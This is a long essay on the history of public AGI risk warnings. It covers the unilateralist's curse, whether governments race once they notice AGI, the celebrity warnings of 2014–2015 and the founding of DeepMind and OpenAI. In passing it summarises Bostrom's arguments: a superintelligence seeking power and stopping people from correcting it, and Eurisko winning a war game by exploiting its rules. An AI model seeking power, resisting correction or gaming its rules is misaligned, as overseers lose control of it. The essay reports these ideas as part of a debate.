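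But consultation can also prevent a warning that would do good. Suppose five people must all agree before anyone gives such a warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that somebody blocks it is again about 41%, and with 20 people it is about 88%. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this as the same problem in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not, so he stayed in the underworld. They apply the principle of conformity equally to people who would block an action alone.

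A majority vote does far better than either rule. If five voters each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1%, whether the statement is harmful or helpful. It is hard to know which rule the community's informal consultations resembled, but an author who dropped a project whenever one respected colleague objected was in effect requiring unanimity.

All of these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Members of a small network who read the same essays and trust the same few thinkers will often make the same mistakes. If all five share every error, the chance of a bad decision is 10% under any rule, so asking colleagues doesn't help.

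I doubt whether the curse applied to AGI warnings as well as people supposed.

The theory fits secrets best, because one person can reveal a secret and no one can undo it. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. A single article about AGI risk is more likely to be forgotten within a week, since public attention usually builds through repetition. Futurists, film-makers and company founders could also draw attention to AGI, and they felt no obligation to defer to anyone. When the people worried about AGI stayed quiet, the public heard mainly from enthusiasts.

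History also poses a problem for the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues admitted. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues responded to the Ellsberg example by suggesting that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggested that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. That is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for the norm against public outreach, because the public can't have a say in whether to hear about AI risk until somebody tells it about the risk.

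### When attention is a hazard

A warning can backfire in this way only if the listener does not already have AGI in mind, is able to do something about it, and is more attracted by the power than frightened by the danger.

Most people cannot build AGI or pay anyone else to do so, but a president, a billionaire or a gifted programmer might. The argument therefore counts more against quiet conversations with officials, donors and technology executives, which the norm permitted, than against a television programme. Publicity adds to the danger mainly because governments notice what voters talk about. A defender of the norm could reply that someone who speaks privately can choose a responsible listener and keep talking until the listener also understands the danger. That is an advantage only if the speaker chooses well, and the founding of several AI companies later cast doubt on that.

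The argument also applies only for a limited time. simeon_c said his advice held only while governments knew little about AGI, and that once they were discussing it, talking about accidents was probably a good strategy. Bostrom's account suggests a slightly stricter test. Mentioning an idea that is already public can still draw more attention to it, so the hazard ends only when one more mention makes little difference to how much people think about it.

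AI companies have done a great deal to bring that about. OpenAI's charter names AGI as the company's goal and defines it as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft counts AGI as achieved once AI can generate $100 billion in profits, according to *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's critical account of the industry. By April 2025, Google was saying AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, as Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

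Once companies spend heavily to tell everyone how powerful AI will be, a warning about AI risk does little more to spread that idea, but it can still add a lot to what people know about losing control of AI. Bostrom observed that the danger sometimes comes from partial information, and that the remedy may then be to provide more. So a warning that could have been harmful in 2013, because it might have given an official the idea that AI would be powerful, could have been helpful in 2023, when the official had already heard this from companies.

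At least some people changed their minds for this reason. In *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready*, from 2023, an effective altruist recalls being slightly against talking to governments about AGI before ChatGPT, for fear that they would invest in it and bring it closer. After ChatGPT's reception and the race it started, the writer came to think that talking to governments was one of the best options available. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had published a broader case for slowing AI down a few months earlier.

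### What governments did when they noticed

According to the theory, governments that discover AGI will race to build it. Their behaviour since 2023 is the best evidence available, but it can't settle the matter. Officials learned about AI from ChatGPT, companies and each other as well as from people worried about extinction, and nobody can observe what governments would have done if those people had kept quiet. Rivalry also began before most politicians had heard of AI risk. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

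The first responses to the public warnings looked more like restraint. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where both the United States and China signed a declaration about the risks, and it set up an institute to test advanced systems. These measures were modest and did not stop anyone from building advanced systems. Still, a government had responded to warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe by hiring people to look for the danger, which no one would have expected from the theory.

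The pessimists' best example is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. In it he predicted AGI within a few years. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* summarises the essay's technical argument, that AI systems become more capable as developers use more data, larger models and more computing power. Aschenbrenner took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but he still urged the United States to move fast and stay ahead of China because he thought a Chinese lead would be worse.

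Aschenbrenner's reasoning resembles Rotblat's in 1939. If people believe that somebody will build the machine anyway, a vivid account of the danger may only make them want to build it first. Advocates of outreach tend to assume that people race because they haven't understood the danger, but Aschenbrenner had understood it better than almost any official could.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenged this conclusion. A country that races to pre-empt a rival may create the race it feared. Even if it wins by a year or two, it has to decide what to do while the rival catches up, and Gwern complained that advocates of racing did not say what it should do.

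Others have used the same premises to argue for restraint. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival who understood this would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded, so racing would risk a war between great powers. This is plausible, but it depends on the rival being alarmed enough to fight and able to find the project. A government that doubts either condition may still decide to race.

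Officials from the United States and China, the two leading competitors in AI, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These steps are hard to explain if governments that grasp the power of AI can only race, as the simplest version of the attention argument holds. But a government can talk to its rival while trying to beat it, and neither step limited how powerful an AI system either country could build.

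Governments' tone became more competitive in 2025. Several researchers criticised the AI summit in Paris that February for its lack of urgency about the risks, and Axios quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere". In July the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. Some people in Washington called for a new Manhattan Project. But most of this concerned ordinary economic and military competition, and few of the officials involved seem to have been thinking of a machine that might rule the world.

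That gap has led some people in the AI safety community to argue that moderate awareness is more dangerous than either low or high awareness. A government that hardly thinks about AGI may still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs, children or deepfakes. A government that fully understands superintelligence may see the machine itself as the threat and seek an agreement with its rivals. A government in between understands that AGI means power but still sees China as the danger, so it races. Statements by American politicians show how easily the ideas of AI as a threat and AI as a source of power mix. One politician quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* mentions people who say that AI will take over the human race, then adds that it is "really powerful stuff".

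The claim is hard to test, partly because "awareness" covers several things, including whether officials expect AGI, how much priority they give it and whom they fear. Specialists also disagree about when the danger peaks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether the danger is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

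If the claim is right, it was a reason to leave governments alone in 2013, but not by 2025, when they were somewhere in the dangerous middle whatever the community did and silence would have kept them there. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* therefore proposes a campaign to convince the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide policy that superintelligence is a real possibility. It is much less clear whether that would move governments past the dangerous middle. *AGI Hype* asks how an advocate who believes that AGI is imminent, and that people should therefore stop building it, can get policymakers to take the second part seriously.

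## 2014 to 2015: celebrity warnings and the press reaction

Warnings about AI risk first reached a mass audience in 2014 and early 2015. Nick Bostrom had warned about superintelligent machines in a philosophy journal in 2011, where few outsiders were likely to notice. His 2014 book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, became a *New York Times* bestseller. By the end of January 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all said publicly that they were worried about AI.

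### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector and go looking for an egg before they have learned how to tame an owl. He thinks people may be doing the same with AI. He argues that the last stage of progress to superintelligence might be quick, because the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and such a machine. He expects trouble for the reasons MIRI had long given: the orthogonality thesis and what he calls instrumental convergence, the usefulness of power to a machine with almost any goal. If people told a superintelligence to make them smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it. Bostrom finds flaws in most of the obvious remedies, including a machine that only answers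 questions. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) thought this analysis much stronger than the book's policy advice, which he found abstract.

### What Musk, Hawking and Gates said

In April 2014, Hawking published an article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that warned against complacency about superintelligent machines. In June, Musk defended his own worries on CNBC with the line "nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition", according to Laura Entis of *Entrepreneur*. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Thousands of people shared or liked the tweet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

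Musk made his most famous remark on 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Kedmey (2014) reported the remark three days later in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. In the longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, Musk also leaned towards regulation, "maybe at the national and international level".

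On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Gates joined them on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He didn't understand why some people were not concerned. But a week earlier he had said that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). Musk also acknowledged that month that "the timeframe is not immediate", according to TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015).

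Most of these remarks were asides. Musk was speaking at an aerospace event, and Gates was answering questions on many subjects. Hawking was replying to a question about the new equipment he used to communicate, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. None of the three worked on AI. Because they were famous, millions of people heard the conclusion that AI could be dangerous, but most never heard the unfamiliar steps that lead to it, which were too long to explain in an aside. MIRI had found over several years that many listeners rejected one of those steps.

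### Demons and killer robots

Some of the coverage was as lurid as the AI safety community might have feared. One headline in the International Business Times began *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*. HotHardware made fun of the demon in a story headed *Could It Be SATAN*. The technology site Silicon UK illustrated Gates's mild comments with a picture of a robot chase, captioned "Crush, kill, destroy", in a story headed *Bill Gates*.

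The demon imagery came from Musk himself, who also told the same MIT audience that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. Not all the coverage was lurid. The BBC's story on Hawking also included the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had built a well-known chatbot and was betting that AI would be a positive force.

MIRI's January 2015 blog post *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* expressed surprise at how positive and thoughtful most of the press coverage had been. It complained, however, that readers had probably retained "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and not the reasoning behind it. It described the debate as a referendum on the word "AI", in which people who associated the word with films imagined mad scientists with a robot army, while people who spent their days testing image-recognition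 software imagined that Bostrom and Hawking were naive technophobes.

That diagnosis is sensible, but it is a guess, since MIRI cited no survey of readers. The striking headlines are not enough to confirm or refute it, because nobody has shown how typical they were.

### The researchers' rebuttals

Many AI researchers were irritated, and some responded publicly. In November, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the news site Robohub reprinted. He told everyone to relax, arguing that the recent progress was in sorting things into categories, and that a program that can pick out pictures of cats doesn't know what a cat is or want anything. A Roomba circles a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting grit, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. Brooks argued that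 a machine bent on evil would need intentions, an understanding of human motives and a way to outmanoeuvre people physically.

Brooks did not believe that faster computers would provide these. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that took new mathematics as well as more computing. He thought it would take spectacular luck to build an AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. The philosopher John Searle went further in a review of Bostrom's book. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that computers have literally "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

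But Bostrom's argument did not require malice. The machine that freezes people's faces into smiles does so without any ill will. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it fielded thousands of tiny, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and decisively beat its human opponents in a national tournament. They had the rules changed, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko won both times without any feelings toward its opponents. This reply works against Searle and against the part of Brooks's case that depends on evil intent. It does not answer Brooks's claim that a machine would need to understand people very well to get the better of them, and that nobody was close to building one.

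MIRI conceded a good deal to Brooks and said he had done an excellent job of dispelling myths about the state of the technology. One LessWrong reader who agreed with most of what he wrote called safety research "probably mostly premature" in a comment on *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*. But Brooks undermined his own timetable by citing a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluding that people were just guessing. If so, his own guess of "most likely, centuries" deserves no more trust than the others. That guess now looks badly wrong, because by the mid-2020s AI systems could hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, although people still dispute whether such systems want anything.

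Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known comparison in February 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a terrible problem there once people had settled the planet, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He expected human-level AI to need very different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and were still much worse than human translators. He worried more about machines displacing workers.

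So Ng's point was about what anyone could usefully do in 2015. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that a year later he told a conference that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". That version is mainly a joke about timescales, an example of how sceptics' arguments also lost their qualifications when they became slogans.

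Two replies to Ng were available at the time. One was Bostrom's suspicion that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than learning to build one, which is a reason to start early even if the machine is decades away. Brundage complained that opinion pieces pointing to the limits of current AI kept missing this. The other reply came from Stuart Russell, in an interview for *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker*. Russell liked to tell AI researchers about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had shown how much energy atoms contain. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of using that energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the papers the next day, went for a walk because he was irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell added that, while nobody was spending billions of dollars to overpopulate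 Mars, people were spending that much to achieve the missing breakthroughs in AI.

The Rutherford story shows only that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is impossible. AI researchers soon provided their own examples. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe what is in a picture. A month later Google announced a system that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.

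Still, Ng had a point that productive work was hard to do at the time. In a review article also called *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015) noted that MIRI's mathematicians had begun proving theorems about safe AI, but that none of the theorems had practical relevance yet. Much of the later alignment research deals with large language models, which nobody could have studied in 2015.

Other specialists doubted there would be a sudden leap. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many different mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suspected that AI might run into a wall of complexity that also limits human minds. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Katja Grace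 found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Brundage, who collected these objections in his review, thought the question was far from settled but that Bostrom had shown it deserved research. The objections count against a takeover by one project within days or weeks, but they do much less to show that people could control very capable machines that arrived gradually.

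Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, refused to have the argument. He told Khatchadourian that fear of AI was a religion, with its own end of the world, and that one doesn't like to criticise other people's religions. He developed the comparison in *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation that the website Edge published in 2014. People who built pyramids in the service of a god were really serving an elite, he said, and talk of helping "the AI" might likewise hide who benefits. This is a fair warning about how the idea could be used, but it has no bearing on whether the machines would be dangerous. Several prominent people joined the discussion on Edge, and MIRI suspected that some of them had not had time to read Bostrom's book. MIRI replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that the case for concern did not rest on extrapolating the growth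 of computer power, and that its own estimates of when human-level AI would arrive were very uncertain.

### The charge of Luddism

Some critics thought the warnings were harmful as well as mistaken. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

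The serious argument behind the insult is that if AI can cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay withholds those benefits, and a frightened public may impose delays to avoid a danger that never existed. Goertzel added that advanced AI might protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered organisms, and that Bostrom had given this too little weight.

Bostrom was an odd target because he came out of transhumanism, whose mood he once described to Khatchadourian as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". He had also paid a company to freeze his body after his death so that future technology might revive him. In a talk to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015, he said it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. Gates had also said he did not want to slow things down. Musk is a harder case because he asked for regulation,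 but he sells electric cars and rockets, so he is not obviously opposed to technology.

The charge had some basis, however. Bostrom's book recommends that society hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, and he plainly considers superintelligence dangerous. Someone who thought the danger imaginary could reasonably see this as a proposal to obstruct progress. The underlying disagreement was about how large the danger was, and calling people Luddites did nothing to resolve it.

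### Whether the press misrepresented Bostrom

Brundage wrote that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". Goertzel's article suggests that journalists were not wholly to blame. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself and expected it within ten or twenty years, much sooner than Brooks or Ng did. He also accepted several of Bostrom's premises that most researchers thought bizarre. But he did not think superintelligence would probably exterminate people, and he accused Bostrom of implying this without quite saying it. Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought it showed only that doom is possible. The book has no matching chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia. Bostrom also wrote that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent machines would seek power and survival, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%.

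Goertzel himself objected that such arguments treat a future AI as a random draw from all possible minds, most of which would not care about people. Engineers will build the machines, and people will teach them. That is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but it depends on the teaching working, and Bostrom's examples of misunderstood instructions are meant to show that it might fail.

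The two reviewers disagreed about what Bostrom had claimed. Brundage, who admired the book, thought Bostrom was arguing that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, but Goertzel found no sentence that said so. Both were specialists who had read several hundred pages of the argument, so a reporter with an afternoon to write about a tweet was unlikely to describe it accurately.

Goertzel also recorded how quickly attitudes had changed. People who heard that he was building AGI used to tell him it was impossible. Now they were as likely to ask whether Google had already done it, and then whether Stephen Hawking wasn't worried that it would kill everybody. Peter Norvig of Google told him that people had suddenly gone from outrage that AI research was failing to outrage that it might succeed.

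### Puerto Rico behind closed doors

FLI held its first large conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, between Hawking's interview with the BBC and Gates's remarks on Reddit. Khatchadourian describes it as a closed-door meeting of AI researchers, legal scholars and members of the AI safety community. Max Tegmark, the host, told Khatchadourian that these were "not people who are usually in the same room", and said someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Tegmark said they were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

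Tegmark's joke suggests why FLI would want privacy. A researcher who admitted to some concern in front of journalists that month risked being quoted in an article illustrated with a robot, and one who scoffed risked a public quarrel with Hawking. In private, either could change their mind. This is an inference from the circumstances, because Tegmark was talking to Khatchadourian about tension between the participants, not about the press. FLI kept the argument private but published what people could agree on in an open letter, which called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial" and was signed by many prominent researchers.

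### What the backlash cost and what the publicity brought

The evidence that the backlash did harm consists of impressions. Khatchadourian thought the polarised atmosphere made it difficult for researchers to take a middle position in public. Bostrom told him that academics had long avoided the subject because they did not want to look like "flaky, crackpot" futurists. In his Royal Society lecture, Bostrom avoided talk of existential risk, although he pressed the audience to think about ethical design. He may have been responding to the controversy, or showing ordinary tact towards a room full of engineers. Neither man named anyone who had lost a job, a grant or a student because of the episode. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at the time about whether it had made them less willing to speak.

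Much of the researchers' hostility came before the celebrities' warnings, so it is also difficult to blame the celebrities for it. Some years before Musk's remark about demons, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and some worried that the meeting itself might raise unfounded alarm. Researchers were more open to the subject in 2015 than they had been at Asilomar. The rapid progress of neural networks may explain much of that change, so it doesn't show that the publicity helped, but it would be hard to explain if the publicity had done serious damage.

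The gains are easier to document. Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and according to Khatchadourian, researchers applied for the money instead of mocking him. About $1.5 million of it went to Bostrom's institute. Bostrom now spoke at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, nearly 200 public intellectuals answered Edge's annual question for 2015, which was about thinking machines and had a prompt that mentioned both superintelligence and Hawking's warning. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who did not expect human-level AI before 2070, told Khatchadourian at the Royal Society that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

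A defender of the quiet norm could argue, with some justification, that the money came from persuading one rich man, which the norm had always allowed, and that the headlines had little to do with it. But Musk seems to have learned about the subject at least partly from books that anyone could buy. Besides *Superintelligence*, he recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. MIRI had judged its own promotion of Barrat's book by counting purchases, which didn't account for how influential a buyer might be. Musk's interest also had effects much harder to value than a grant, because he helped to found OpenAI in December 2015.

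## From 2015: whether the warnings helped to start the race

The founding of OpenAI became the AI safety community's most cited example of warnings backfiring. In the usual telling, a few people spent years warning that AI might destroy humanity, and some rich and able men believed them and tried to build it first. Sam Altman, who started OpenAI with Musk and others in December 2015, endorsed a version of this account. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many in Altman's circle in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

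The story that the warnings helped start the race combines three claims: that they motivated the founders, that they brought in money, and that they made AGI arrive sooner. Each could be true without the others. A warning may motivate a founder whose money comes from Microsoft. A laboratory that owes both its motive and its money to a warning may still not make AGI arrive sooner, if Google would have done the same work in the same year.

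### DeepMind and the 2010 Summit

DeepMind's founders wanted AGI without anyone having to frighten them into it. Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a game designer and then a neuroscientist, pitched the company to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. According to McDowell (2026), he recalled at Stanford in June 2026 that people were "quite confused". His co-founder Shane Legg wanted to build AGI and also worried about it. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found the idea "completely bonkers". *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

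That scene gave DeepMind access to an investor. Hassabis spoke about using neuroscience to build AGI at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and DeepMind still recommends the talk in *Demis Hassabis*. He also went to a party at Peter Thiel's house, planning to talk about chess. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on New York Times reporting, he told Thiel how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel made DeepMind's first major investment.

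Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind get funded. But the two men who did business at the Summit didn't have to believe that AI was dangerous, and the Summit would have helped DeepMind just as much without any warnings. Jaan Tallinn's investment is a better example of a warning that led to funding, because the Singularity Institute had persuaded him of the danger. His fund joined DeepMind's later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

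### How Musk came to fear DeepMind

Musk knew the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but one of the warnings that affected him most came from Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. For a time Musk thought a colony on Mars would be a refuge if AI went wrong. Hassabis persuaded him otherwise on a visit to Musk's rocket factory, according to a magazine profile quoted in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 LessWrong post. Hassabis said that he was working on the most important project in the world, superintelligence, and that AI would simply follow people to Mars.

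Musk invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. This may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong contributor's account of Mallaby's biography. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Fortune (2023) puts the price at $600 million, and says OpenAI's founders created it in response to the purchase and because they feared a Google monopoly.

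Musk has given a more personal explanation. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night, and Page did not take it seriously enough. At a party, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours people over digital forms of life. Readers collected several accounts of this quarrel in the comments on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a LessWrong compilation of documents from Musk's later lawsuit. The New York Times places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when he and Altman were already planning their laboratory, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. The quarrel could have prompted those plans only if it happened on the earlier date.

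Mallaby also describes an episode that reflects badly on private persuasion. Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single careful project, and DeepMind invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. This is largely Hassabis's side of the story, but if it is accurate, a confidential arrangement for overseeing one AI developer helped to create another.

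### What the emails show

In 2015 Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as potentially the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as quoted in Project Flux's *A look back to Sam Altman's AGI timeline*. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, could start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

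Altman's case for building AI depended on his belief that nobody could stop its development. He drew on the warnings for the claim that AI was dangerous, but they did not imply that restraint was hopeless. The AI safety community did little at the time to dispute his belief, and Katja Grace did not publish her general case for slowing AI down until 2022.

By 24 June Altman planned for the laboratory to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Altman also mentioned a "regulation letter", which he wanted to hold back until the laboratory was under way and then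 release with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk answered "Agree on all", as Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* also records. The two men therefore put a private project to build AGI ahead of a public appeal for regulation.

They did want the public's attention for the project itself. In November Musk suggested making the launch announcement appeal more to general readers, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He also thought a $100 million budget would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment.

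On 11 December, a few hours before OpenAI's launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in the new laboratory. The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a 2017 email that Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create one, and added that it would therefore be a bad idea to choose a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

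These emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, whom he accused of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury never reached the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, so the verdict does not settle why the founders acted.

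The emails are better evidence of that than anyone's later recollections, but they have weaknesses too. Altman was trying to interest Musk, who was very rich and already known to fear AI, so he had reason to stress the threat from Google. Each side in the lawsuit also had reason to publicise whatever embarrassed the other. OpenAI, for instance, drew attention to a November 2015 message in which Musk questioned the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

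### The reaction at the time

The best-known objection, Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), appeared six days after the launch. Alexander imagines that the elites of 1920 foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one country will monopolise it. They then discover a bomb that anyone can make from Model T Ford parts, but that destroys a hemisphere if the maker gets a detail wrong. They declare victory over monopoly and post the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

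Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, objected to OpenAI's promise to share its work. Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought the real contest was between a "Dr. Good", who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and a "Dr. Amoral", who does not bother. Dr. Amoral would be faster if the two were otherwise evenly matched, so the hope, he argued, was always that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she published her results, Dr. Amoral could download them and skip the tests.

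This argument assumes that AI will improve very quickly at some point and that it will be hard to control. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made more sense if both assumptions were false, but in that case he saw little to fear from a monopoly. Microsoft had once seemed about to take over the internet, and then Apple and Google overtook it. Governments could also break up a company that grew too strong. He found it hard to describe a future in which AI improved slowly enough and was controllable enough for sharing it to be safe, yet was powerful enough for one company's lead to be a disaster.

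On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent the essay to Musk, one of the people it criticised, and complained that OpenAI's leaders were praising open-source AI in interviews as if it solved the safety problem. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy and helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Within three weeks of the essay's publication, Musk and Sutskever had privately conceded much of Alexander's point.

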